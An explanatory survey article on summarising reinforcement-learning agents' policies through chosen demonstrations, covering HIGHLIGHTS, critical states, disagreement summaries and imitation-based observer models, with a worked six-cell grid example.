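# Summarising AI agent policies through demonstrations and behavioural reconstruction

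## What a policy summary is and how a policy is reconstructed from it

A policy summary is a small set of examples of an artificial agent's behaviour that lets someone who sees only those examples predict what the agent will do in other situations. The agent might be a robot vacuum, a self-driving car or a program that recommends drug treatments. Its *policy* is the rule that determines its action in every situation it can meet. Policy summaries are part of explainable reinforcement learning, which aims to make agents that learned by trial and error understandable to their users.

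A self-driving car's decisions depend on speed, weather, road conditions, distances and the readings of many sensors, which combine into more situations than anyone could watch the car handle. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) note in *Agent Strategy Summarization* that even a very experienced driver has probably never met or thought about many of these situations, such as a child running out after a ball or a tyre exploding on the car ahead. People still need some idea of what a system will do next to choose between systems, work alongside them and decide how much to leave to them.

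Watching an agent for longer may not help much, so the practical question is which few examples to show. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, point out that a car alone on a highway stays in its lane at the speed limit whether its design favours caution or haste, so hours of such driving don't show a passenger which it favours. A single merge in traffic is far more informative. If the car brakes and merges behind another vehicle, it probably puts safety well ahead of speed, and a passenger who has seen this is less likely to be alarmed when it brakes suddenly again.

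Amir and colleagues proposed policy summarisation as a separate research problem in 2018, under the name "strategy summarization". Most earlier work had explained single decisions after the fact, but they wanted to describe the agent's overall behaviour in advance. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) illustrates the difference with a medical example. An explanation of one decision gives the reasons a system prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, while a summary shows patients in various conditions and the treatment the system would assign to each. Their proposal also covered how to represent states in terms a person can follow, and how to build an interface for exploring them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers research up to 2024, lists 29 works on policy summaries, 13 of which show sequences of states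 and actions. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to write summaries in words from logs of an agent's behaviour, partly because users can watch only a limited number of demonstrations.

### The basic terms, in a world of six cells

Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which is a list of situations, available moves, consequences and rewards. A small example, adapted from *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018), is a grid with two rows of three cells. The top left cell is an exit, where the run ends. The top middle cell is grey and the rest are white. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step in a white cell and −4 for each step in the grey cell.

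| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | exit | grey (cost 4): agent goes left | white (cost 1): agent goes down |
| **Bottom** | white (cost 1): agent goes up | white (cost 1): agent goes left | white (cost 1): agent goes left |

A *state* is the agent's situation, here the cell it occupies. An *action* is a move it can make: up, down, left or right. The *transition* rule gives the next state. In this world every move succeeds, except that a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. If the floor were slippery, the rule would instead give probabilities, such as a nine in ten chance that a step to the left ends in the cell to the left.

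The *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step. A cost is a negative reward, so a step in the grey cell earns −4. Designers use rewards to set up trade-offs. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, describes a robot vacuum that receives a large reward for picking up dirt and a large penalty for falling down stairs, so it may take a cautious path to dirt near a staircase. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Often the sum includes a *discount*, a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81. Brown and Niekum used 0.9 in their grid. The version here has no discount, so readers can add up routes by hand.

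The direct route from the top right cell to the exit takes one step in a white cell and one in the grey cell, for a total penalty of 5. The detour along the bottom row takes four steps in white cells, for a total penalty of 4, so the agent goes down. From every other cell, the shortest route also has the lowest penalty. If the grey cell's penalty were 2, the direct route's total would be only 3, and the agent would go left from the top right cell as well. A change in the reward can therefore alter the policy in one cell and leave it unchanged in the others.

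A *Q-value* is the return an agent gets if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. In the top right cell, the Q-value is −4 for going down and −5 for going left. It is also −5 for going up or right, because the agent hits the wall, wastes a step and then still has to take the detour.

A *feature* is a property of a state that matters to the reward or to comparing states. In this grid, the only feature that affects the reward is colour. Brown and Niekum, like most researchers in this area, write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) records whether cell s is white or grey, and the weights w are −1 for white and −4 for grey. An observer therefore needs to learn only these two weights to know the reward in all six cells.

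### Choosing the examples

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, put the choice of a summary into one line:

maximise ρ( π̂(T, M), π* ) over all sets T with |T| = k

The summary T is a set of k pairs, each containing a state and the action the agent takes there. The agent's true policy is π*. M is a model of the *observer*, the person or program that sees the summary, and π̂(T, M) is the *reconstruction*, the full policy that such an observer would infer from T. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are. In principle the procedure is simple. It works out the policy that the observer would infer from each candidate summary, uses ρ to compare that policy with π*, and keeps the candidate whose reconstruction is most similar.

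A simple observer might assume that the agent goes left in every cell the summary leaves out. If the summary has room for two of the five cells that have an action, there are ten possible summaries. Only one lets this observer recover the whole policy. It shows the top right cell (down) and the bottom left cell (up), the only two where the agent does not go left, and the observer guesses the other three correctly. An observer with a different assumption would need to see different cells.

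Checking every candidate summary quickly becomes impractical. Lage and colleagues used a nine-by-nine grid and summaries of 24 states, among other settings, and there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 24 cells from 81. Brown and Niekum add that each candidate set of demonstrations would require solving a new learning problem. Practical methods therefore build the summary in steps, adding whatever helps most at each one. Each addition may be a single state-action pair or a *trajectory*, a short run of consecutive states and actions. One of the 24-state summaries that Lage and colleagues showed to people consisted of six trajectories of four actions each. Brown and Niekum look for the smallest set of demonstrations that brings the observer close enough to the agent's policy, instead of fixing k.

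Both versions are cases of *machine teaching*, the study of how to choose training examples for a learner when the teacher knows the right answer. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how this knowledge reduces the number of examples needed. A learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 from numbers labelled "below" or "above". It needs roughly a thousand random examples to get within 0.001. A learner who can choose which numbers to ask about needs about ten, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to give only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

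The designer of a policy summary already has the policy, and a computer can look up the agent's action in any state. The hard part is conveying the policy to a person in a few examples. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist in much the same position, who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock but cannot transfer that knowledge directly into a student's head and so has to pick good samples.

The saving depends on knowing how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues compare the learner to a decoder: the same examples, run through a different decoder, yield a different result. One point is enough to teach the slope of a line through the origin to a learner that fits the data by ordinary least squares. A learner whose method shrinks all slopes towards zero will draw too flat a line from the same point, and the teacher has to move the point off the true line to compensate. The designer of a policy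 summary, as Lage and colleagues define it, cannot make that correction, because each pair must show what the agent really does. The only thing left to adjust is which states appear. (Narayan, who builds on the framework of Lage and colleagues, does show people wrong demonstrations, but openly, as mistakes for them to correct.)

### Two kinds of observer

Lage and colleagues consider two main candidates for M. An *imitation observer* predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar states, without considering the purpose of its actions. A *reward-inferring observer* first works out which rewards would make the observed actions sensible, then plans as the agent would under those rewards. The corresponding machine learning techniques are imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning.

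Suppose both observers see a single pair from the grid, in which the agent goes down from the top right cell. The imitation observer looks for similar cells, may well settle on the other cell in the right-hand column, and predicts that the agent goes down there too, into the wall. The reward-inferring observer knows where the exit is and tries to explain why the agent turned away from it. The likely reason is that the grey cell reduces the reward more than the detour does, in which case the agent should carry on left along the bottom row and then up. This prediction is correct, but making it requires a map, a known exit and the ability to plan a route. Many real settings are less predictable. Lage and colleagues used a simulator of HIV treatment as one of their test domains, where it is much harder to foresee how a drug will change a patient's measurements, and they expected people to be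 less able to reason from rewards there.

Psychology gives some support to both kinds of observer. Lage and colleagues cite evidence that people explain others' actions by inferring beliefs and desires, which fits the reward-inferring observer. For the imitation observer, they cite exemplar theory, which holds that people classify a new object by its similarity to remembered ones, and planning research in which people sometimes repeat what worked before. The planning research is about people choosing their own actions, though, so applying it to how they predict someone else's, let alone a machine's, is conjecture.

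A designer can guess wrong about the observer, so two more terms are useful. The *extraction model* is the M that the designer builds into the algorithm that picks the examples. The *reconstruction model* is how the observer actually generalises from them. Some methods have no extraction model and pick states by a rule of thumb, such as how much is at stake in them.

### Measuring the reconstruction

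Lage and colleagues score a reconstruction in two ways. *Reconstruction accuracy* is the share of states outside the summary in which the observer correctly predicts the agent's action. They exclude states in the summary because the observer has already seen what the agent does there. *Value difference* is the absolute difference between the expected returns of the agent's policy and the reconstructed policy, both calculated using the agent's rewards.

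Suppose the observer who expects "left" by default gets a poorer summary, which shows only the bottom left cell (up) and the bottom middle cell (left). Of the three remaining cells, the observer predicts the top middle and bottom right correctly and the top right incorrectly, so accuracy is two thirds. To calculate the value difference, let the agent start in each of the five cells equally often. The average cost of reaching the exit is 2.8 under the true policy and 3.0 under the reconstructed policy, because the cost from the top right is 5 instead of 4. The value difference is therefore 0.2.

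Lage and colleagues report both accuracy and value difference because their two methods optimise different things. The method for imitation observers directly minimises wrong predictions. The method for reward-inferring observers searches for a reward under which the agent's policy is optimal, which reduces the value difference indirectly. A good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the other. In their study with people, they measured only accuracy, by showing participants a summary and asking them to predict the agent's action in nine states that it did not include.

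## Choosing states by importance, without a model of the observer

Methods with no model of the observer usually rank states by how much depends on the agent's choice there, and show the highest-ranked ones. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the resulting summary to the videos that sports scouts prepare, which show a player's key moments instead of whole games.

### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir define the importance of a state as the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

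I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

A state is important if the worst action there would leave the agent much worse off than the best one. For example, missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, but missing a turn in a city matters little if the next turn gets the driver there at about the same time. This measure is older than policy summaries. Saulières traces it to work by Clouse in 1996, and other researchers had used it to decide when one program should advise another that is still learning.

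The table below applies it to the six-cell grid. The last column gives a related score, the best Q-value minus the average Q-value, which comes up again under critical states.

| Cell | Agent's action | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top middle (grey) | left | −4 | −8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Bottom middle | left | −2 | −5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Bottom left | up | −1 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
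| Bottom right | left | −3 | −5 | 2 | 1 |
| Top right | down | −4 | −5 | 1 | 0.75 |

HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent runs in a simulator. At every step, it computes the importance of the current state and adds the state to the summary if there is room. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important one only if it scores higher. A single frame would mean little to a viewer, so the algorithm saves a clip of the surrounding states and actions. It then waits a set number of steps before considering another state, which keeps the clips from overlapping. Amir and Amir used 50 simulated games, five clips of 40 states each and a gap of 50 states. Each clip continued for ten states after the important one, so viewers saw what the decision led to.

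The most important states in a game often look alike, so a short summary can use most of its clips to show the same narrow escape. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of HIGHLIGHTS, compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces that state if the new one is more important. This lets a less important but unusual state stay in the summary.

To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents. Everyone saw summaries from HIGHLIGHTS and from two simpler methods, one that showed the first five clips of play and one that picked five clips at random.

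The odds of choosing the better agent (right choices divided by wrong ones) were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. Amir and Amir think that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart in any summary, and that even random clips were enough to tell the weakest from the strongest. The opening clips misled people about the weakest and strongest agents, probably because the strongest agent took more risks early on.

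A second experiment, with 48 people, added the diverse version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, the odds of a correct choice were about four times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. Participants often mentioned that the weaker agent's summary showed a ghost catching Pac-Man. The two versions did not differ significantly for the other two pairs. The basic version again beat random clips, with the odds of a correct choice about three times as high.

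People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out.

### Critical states and trust

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, show people similar states for a different purpose. They want users to compare the states in which the agent strongly prefers certain actions with the states they consider critical themselves. A self-driving car's critical states might include an empty crossing where it stops, or leave out a pedestrian crossing elsewhere for whom it should stop. Either mistake suggests that the car has not learned something basic, and a user who notices it can refuse to use the car or be ready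 to take the wheel.

They define a critical state in two ways. In the first, a state is critical if the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the available actions, falls below a threshold. In the second, a state is critical if the highest Q-value exceeds the average by more than a threshold. Using the average rather than the lowest Q-value matters when there are many actions. Suppose 1 of 200 steering angles causes a crash and the other 199 are equally good. The highest minus the lowest is then the full drop in Q-value from crashing, while the highest minus the average is only a two-hundredth of that drop.

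The entropy definition can fail when an agent is trained only to maximise its return. Such an agent may learn to always take the same action in any given state, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a method that also rewards random behaviour where it barely reduces the return. Even then, they found the Q-value definition more reliable.

Their first study used Pong, a table tennis video game, and 72 participants. Five groups saw hand-made sets of critical states, one correct and four with a single flaw each. The sixth group learned only that the agent wins 95% of its games. A wrong action in a critical state sharply reduced trust, but leaving out a critical state or including a harmless one did not significantly reduce it. Almost half of the people who saw the correct set still chose to take control in critical situations that the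 agent could handle.

In the second study, 60 people judged two trained driving policies that crashed about equally often, once every 700 steps and once every 640, though the worse one failed in a few simple traffic scenes. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another saw random states, and a third watched a minute of driving. The critical-states group tended to trust the better policy more, but the difference was not significant. When asked when they would take control, people in that group chose to do so significantly more often with the worse policy, while the other groups did not.

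The same group was less inclined than the others to take control from either policy. Critical states therefore helped people tell the two policies apart, but also raised trust in the one that failed in simple traffic.

### Showing where two agents disagree

Separate summaries may not help a person much in choosing between two good agents, because both agents probably have much the same important states and act correctly in them. In the grid, the usual agent and one with a penalty of only 2 for the grey cell act differently only in the top right cell. That cell has the lowest importance for the first agent and ties for the lowest for the second, so two-cell summaries would show both agents only in cells where they act alike.

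In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) look directly for states where two agents disagree. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and at each step the program checks what the other agent would do in the same state. When the two differ, the second agent plays on alone for a few steps and then returns to the leader's path. The program later swaps the roles, because the leader determines which parts of the game the program checks.

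This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the program ranks them by the states they lead to. It puts both agents' Q-values on a common scale and adds them to estimate how good each state is. It then uses this estimate to compare the states the two agents reach after acting separately for a few steps. If one car overtakes on the left, the other overtakes on the right and both soon reach the same position, the disagreement scores close to zero.

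Amitai and Amir ran two studies comparing disagreement summaries with HIGHLIGHTS. In the first, 74 people tried to pick the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The pairs were drawn from three agents, which averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. People who saw disagreements chose correctly significantly more often for all three pairs. Some of those who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because of a single clip in which the frog leapt between logs.

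The second study gave weaker results. Its 45 participants watched highway-driving agents that were rewarded for different things, such as speed or distance from other cars, and said which agent showed a given trait more strongly. Disagreement summaries did significantly better in one comparison. In the other, they did worse on one question, though not significantly. The method seems good at showing which agent is better, but there is less evidence that it shows how agents differ. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) builds on the method to show these differences, and also records the states that the two agents reach after each disagreement.

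### Ranking whole runs

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) score complete runs instead of single states. They multiply the Q-value gap in each state by an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal, then average the products over the run. To explain the highest-scoring run, they return to each of its states, forbid the action the agent took there, and let the agent continue. If every alternative turns out worse, the viewer can see why the agent chose the original path.

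They tested the score on both good and bad runs collected throughout training. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five runs with the largest plain Q-value gaps all lasted until the 1,000-step limit, with an average reward of 117. The five runs that the new score ranked highest averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, the difference was small, at 70.0 steps against 68.8.

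These figures show that the new score finds successful runs, but that is not quite what a summary is for. Someone who sees only an agent's best runs may overrate it. Amir and Amir wanted their summaries to include failures too, and the clip of Pac-Man's capture shows why. Clifford F and colleagues did not show the runs to users. They also note that their method offers less insight into a fully trained agent, because most of its runs are nearly identical in quality.

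Two papers use important states to train agents rather than to inform people. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) trains an adversary to disturb an agent's actions within a fixed limit, scores the states in a set of demonstrations by how much is at stake, and uses the scores to adjust how often training draws on each state. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) searches failed runs of language-model agents for steps at which a different action would have led to success. It checks the outcome instead of relying on an estimated gap. This check would be a useful safeguard in summaries too.

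### What importance leaves out

The importance of a state measures how much reward a mistake there would lose, but in the grid the most important states tell a viewer almost nothing about the others. A two-cell summary chosen by importance shows the top middle and bottom middle cells, and the agent goes left in both. An observer who already assumes "left" everywhere learns nothing from this summary, and predicts the bottom right cell correctly but the bottom left and top right cells wrongly, an accuracy of one third. This observer needed to see the two cells it got wrong, but the top right cell ranks last in importance. An observer who reasons about rewards does little better, since going left in the two middle cells fits a grey penalty of 2 as well as one of 4.

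Something similar happened in the highway study. By coincidence, the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the agent that kept its distance from other cars showed it only in the bottom lane. The other agent in the comparison was rewarded for driving in that lane, and participants did poorly on one of the questions about the pair. HIGHLIGHTS doesn't check what viewers might conclude from such a pattern. Amir and Amir raise a related problem. Their summaries don't show how often a situation arises, so people may give a single event too much or too little weight.

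How often a state is visited would not be a good substitute for its importance. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) models the logs of language-model agents as a small set of states and measures how much worse the model fits without each one. In one set of logs, the state for user messages made up only 1.9% of visits, but removing it almost completely destroyed the model's fit.

The Q-values are the agent's own estimates and may also be wrong. Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. Its summary could then omit the situations it handles badly. Huang and colleagues hope that viewers will notice such gaps, but in their Pong study a missing critical state did not significantly reduce trust.

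Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far such estimates can be off. They replaced an agent's next few actions with random ones, repeated this many times in simulation, and recorded the average loss of reward. They compared this loss with the gap between the agent's best and worst actions, measured in Q-values for one type of agent and in log probabilities for another. In two Atari games the relationship was weak and noisy. In the space shooter Beamrider, the agent lost almost no reward in many of the states with the largest gaps, even after as many as four random actions. In Pong, the estimates of importance were too low for some situations, even though the agent averaged more than 20 of a possible 21 points.

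A noisy measure can still help identify which moments to examine. Grushin and colleagues used the gap to estimate how many random actions an agent could take before its expected loss passed a set limit. For one Beamrider agent, the 5% of moments with the least room for error by this estimate contained 47% of its losses.

The choice of formula also matters. Amir and Amir acknowledge that subtracting the worst Q-value from the best makes little sense where there are many actions, because no competent agent would consider the worst one. The version of HIGHLIGHTS that Amitai and Amir used subtracts the second-best Q-value from the best. In the grid, this gives the grey cell a score of 2 and leaves the other four cells tied at 1. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that the definition of importance varies between environments.

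The case for these methods is largely practical. A designer who models a reward-inferring observer has to supply a list of features or candidate rewards, which is hard to do for a video game. HIGHLIGHTS needs only a simulator and the agent's Q-values, and it builds the summary as the games run. The diverse version also needs a measure of how similar two states are, but this need not be made by hand. Huang and colleagues grouped similar driving states using the internal features of the agent's own neural network. As *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) points out, the drawback of this simplicity is that every user gets the same examples, whatever they already know.

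The methods also have a different goal. Someone deciding which agent to use, or when to take over from it, mainly needs to see how it acts when a mistake would have serious consequences, and doesn't need to predict its action in every state. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that the early user studies dealt mainly with perceived skill and trust, and proposes further criteria for choosing what to show. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticises this line of work for relying only on user studies for evaluation, which makes it hard to scale. None of the experiments described here asked people to predict an agent's next action, though Amir and Amir suggested in 2018 that future studies should.

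## Choosing states for an observer who copies similar cases

Some methods choose a summary for an imitation observer, who expects the agent to repeat what it did in similar states. Earlier methods that modelled the observer assumed that people infer rewards. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues tried the imitation assumption instead in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), and developed it into a full method later that year.

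### Why people might copy

Exemplar theory gives one reason to expect observers to copy similar cases. It holds that people classify a new object by its similarity to remembered ones, not by a rule or definition. The psychologists Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer, who set out the theory in 1978, calculated overall similarity by multiplying the similarities of each feature, so one serious mismatch can make two objects dissimilar even if they match in every other way. In a policy summary, the remembered examples are the states a person has seen, and the categories are the agent's actions.

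The other reason comes from research on planning. Lage and colleagues cite a 2005 account by Nathaniel Daw and others, in which the brain has two ways of choosing an action. The *model-based* system predicts the outcome of each action and how good it would be. The *model-free* system relies on past experience of the same situation and doesn't look ahead. A commuter who takes the usual turning on a day when the road is closed is probably relying on the model-free system.

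Studies of how people learn from others are closer to the setting of a policy summary. *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* distinguishes between two strategies people use when they watch someone else, which are copying the person's past actions and working out the person's goals to act on those. The paper reports two brain-imaging studies of how the brain decides between these strategies, the second a pre-registered replication of the first. However, people in such experiments are also learning what to do themselves, which is a different task from predicting what a machine will do.

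### How known actions spread to other states

Lage and colleagues modelled the copying observer with a *Gaussian random field*. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty introduced this technique in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (2003) to classify large collections of items when only a few have labels. Each state is a node in a graph. The edge between two states has a large weight if their features are similar and a weight close to zero if they are not. Each state in the summary is labelled with the action the agent takes there, and the observer has to work out the labels for the other states.

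The calculation deals with one action at a time, for example "left". A state in the summary has the value 1 if the agent goes left there and 0 if it does anything else, and these values stay fixed. Every other state receives a value f between 0 and 1. The method chooses these values to make

E(f) = ½ Σ v(s, s′) · (f(s) − f(s′))²

as small as possible, where v(s, s′) is the weight between states s and s′ and the sum covers all pairs of states. A difference in value between two states adds a lot to the total if the states are similar and almost nothing if they are not. The name "Gaussian random field" refers to a probability distribution over all possible sets of values, in which a smaller E means a higher probability. The observer uses the most probable set.

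At the minimum, the value of each unlabelled state is the weighted average of the values of all the states connected to it. Many of those states are unlabelled too, so their values depend on one another and the observer has to solve for all of them together. The solution is

π̂_U = − L_UU⁻¹ L_UT π_T

T is the set of states in the summary, and U is the set of remaining, unlabelled states. π_T is the list of known ones and zeros, and π̂_U is the list of values to find. L is the *graph Laplacian*, a table with a row and a column for each state. Its diagonal holds the total weight of each state's edges to other states, and every other entry is minus the weight between two states. L_UT is the part with rows for unlabelled states and columns for summary states, and L_UU is the part with rows and columns for unlabelled states. Multiplying π_T by −L_UT adds up the direct support for "left" that each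 unlabelled state gets from the summary. Multiplying by the inverse of L_UU then accounts for support that arrives through other unlabelled states.

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty also describe the result as a random walk. A walker starts at an unlabelled state and keeps moving to other states, with similar states more likely at each step, until it reaches a labelled one. The value f is the probability that the agent goes left in the state where the walk ends.

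To handle more than two actions, Lage and colleagues repeat the calculation for each action against all the others, an approach called *one-versus-rest*. Each state then has one value per action, and the values add up to 1. The observer predicts an action if its value is above 0.5. With four or five actions, it may be that none exceeds 0.5, and the natural choice is then the action with the highest value.

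The six-cell grid is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the observer considers two cells similar if they share a side, gives every such pair a weight of 1, and ignores the exit. The summary shows the top right cell (down) and the bottom left cell (up). The other three cells then have these values:

| Unseen cell | Value for "down" | Value for "up" | Value for "left" | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
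| Top middle | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | left |
| Bottom right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | left |
| Bottom middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | left |

For instance, the value for "down" in the top middle cell is the average of the values in its two neighbours, 1 in the top right and 0.5 in the bottom middle. All the predictions are wrong, because the summary contains no example of "left" and this observer cannot predict an action it has never seen. The same two cells were the ideal summary, though, for the observer who assumes "left" by default.

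The model gives its observer an advantage that a person may not have. The observer can pass labels along chains of unlabelled states, each similar to the next, and so label states that look nothing like the original example. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty demonstrate this with points arranged in two spirals. Starting from two labelled points, their program correctly labels 184 others by following the spirals, where a direct comparison with the nearest labelled points would fail. The program can do this because it has the features of every point. In exemplar theory, people compare a new case only with the examples they remember, and someone who has seen the records of a dozen patients has no other records to link those patients to a dissimilar one.

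### What counts as similar

The formula that turns two lists of features into a weight is called the *kernel*. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty use

v(s, s′) = exp( − Σ (x_d − x′_d)² / σ_d² )

where x_d and x′_d are the values of feature d in the two states, and σ_d is the *length scale* for that feature. The length scale determines how quickly similarity falls as the feature values move apart. If two states differ by 1 in a single feature, their weight is 0.99 with a length scale of 10, 0.37 with a length scale of 1, and practically zero with a length scale of 0.1. Like Medin and Schaffer's rule, this formula in effect multiplies the similarities of the separate features.

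When the length scale is very large, all states look about equally similar, and the observer predicts the summary's most common action everywhere. When it is very small, the observer relies on nearest neighbours. It gives the unlabelled state closest to any labelled one the same label, then repeats the process with the newly labelled state included. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty expect this to work poorly unless the groups of states are extremely well separated. Lage and colleagues tried length scales of 0.1 and 1, both with this type of kernel and with a polynomial kernel, which raises a measure of overlap between two lists of features to the power of 2 or 3. They kept the settings that gave the best reconstructions, so they fitted the observer to the agent's policy rather than to evidence about how people judge similarity.

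Giving each feature its own length scale allows some features to matter more than others, and a very large length scale makes the observer ignore a feature. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty tested this by classifying handwritten ones and twos. Accuracy was 94.7% with the same length scale for all 256 pixels, and 98.0% after the program had learned a separate one for each pixel.

The list of features matters even more than the kernel, because two unseen states with identical features always get the same prediction. In the six-cell grid, an observer who compared cells by colour alone couldn't tell the four white cells apart, although the agent goes left in two, up in one and down in one. Lage and colleagues had this problem in their larger grid, so they also gave the imitation observer the colours of the neighbouring cells. The reward-inferring observer, who can plan a route, used only the colour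 of the cell itself.

They also used different features for the two observers in a small version of Pac-Man. The reward-inferring observer had the distance to the nearest food, and whether Pac-Man had eaten it or been caught. The imitation observer had the *direction* of the nearest food and, for each direction, whether a wall or a ghost was in the way. The agent in this game simply heads for the nearest food it can reach without meeting the ghost, so these features nearly describe its policy, and an imitation observer's success there depends heavily on the choice of features. A person looking at the same screen may notice other things. Some participants in the study by Lage and colleagues reasoned from a cell's position, which did not affect the agent's choices.

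### Picking the examples one at a time

Given this observer, the method builds the summary step by step. It takes each state-action pair that is not yet in the summary, adds it provisionally, recalculates all the observer's predictions and counts the errors in the states that remain unseen. It keeps the pair that leaves the fewest errors, then repeats the process until the summary is full. In symbols, each step chooses

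(s, a)* = arg min over (s, a) in U of Σ 1[ a′ ≠ π̂⁺(s′) ]

where the sum covers every other pair (s′, a′) in U, π̂⁺ is the observer's set of predictions after seeing (s, a), and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Lage and colleagues print their formula with an equals sign in place of ≠, so it counts correct predictions, and minimising that count would select the least helpful examples. They write that the method minimises the error, and *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* describes the aim as maximum accuracy on unseen states, so the equals sign must be a misprint.

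This step-by-step search takes much less computation than checking every possible summary. A 24-cell summary of the nine-by-nine grid needs fewer than 1,700 recalculations. However, the search never revises a choice, so it may miss two examples that are useful only together.

At the first step in the six-cell grid, the observer has only one example to copy, so it predicts the demonstrated action everywhere. If the example is the bottom middle cell (left), the observer is right about the top middle and bottom right cells and wrong about the bottom left and top right, for a score of two out of four. If the example is the top right cell (down), all four predictions are wrong, because the agent goes down nowhere else. The bottom left cell (up) also scores zero, and the other two "left" cells also score two.

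Suppose the method settles on the bottom middle cell, and the observer again treats cells that share a side as similar. The candidates for the second place compare as follows:

| Second example | Predictions for the three unseen cells |
|---|---|
| Bottom left (up) | two right, one wrong |
| Top middle (left) | one right, two wrong |
| Bottom right (left) | one right, two wrong |
| Top right (down) | one wrong, two tied between "left" and "down" |

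The method adds the bottom left cell, which gives an accuracy of two thirds. None of the ten possible two-cell summaries does better with this observer.

The method adapts *active learning*, in which a program chooses which items it wants an expert to label. The program doesn't know the expert's answer in advance, so to judge how useful a question would be, it has to estimate both what the expert will say and how many of its own predictions will be wrong afterwards. Lage and colleagues already had the agent's action in every state, so they could use the true values instead of estimates.

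This matters most where the observer is confident and wrong. After seeing only that the agent goes left in the bottom middle cell, the observer in the grid gives "left" a value of 1 everywhere. An active learner that estimated its errors from its own uncertainty would expect no errors and stop asking questions. The designer of the summary can see that two of the four predictions are wrong.

*Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) adds that a learner who has to ask questions doesn't know which states the expert's behaviour leads to, and that standard methods tend to waste questions on uninformative ones. A designer, by contrast, can run the agent, record the states it visits and count errors only in those states.

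### Typical cases and exceptions

Because the method counts errors, it tends to show typical behaviour first. An example of a common action in an ordinary state corrects many predictions. An example of an exception always removes one error, since the observer no longer has to guess that state, and it also corrects any similar exceptions. But it may make predictions wrong for similar states where the agent acts as usual.

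Both exceptions in the grid illustrate this. The top right cell touches two cells where the agent goes left, so showing "down" there makes both predictions uncertain. The bottom left cell touches only the bottom middle, whose label is already fixed, so showing "up" there does no harm. The method therefore picks the bottom left cell and leaves out the top right, the only cell where the agent chooses the detour.

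In a real application, the omission could be serious. Suppose a car brakes for pedestrians in hundreds of recorded states but fails to brake in five, all involving someone pushing a bicycle. If the features barely reflect the bicycle, showing one failure would lead the observer to expect the car to hit ordinary pedestrians too. This would increase the number of prediction errors, so the method would leave the failure out. If the bicycle makes a large difference to the features, the five states form their own group, and showing one corrects the observer's predictions for the other four. The method may still choose examples from larger groups of harmless states instead, because it gives every error the same weight. A designer could weight each error by the importance of the state, and Lage and colleagues suggest combining their approach with methods based on important states.

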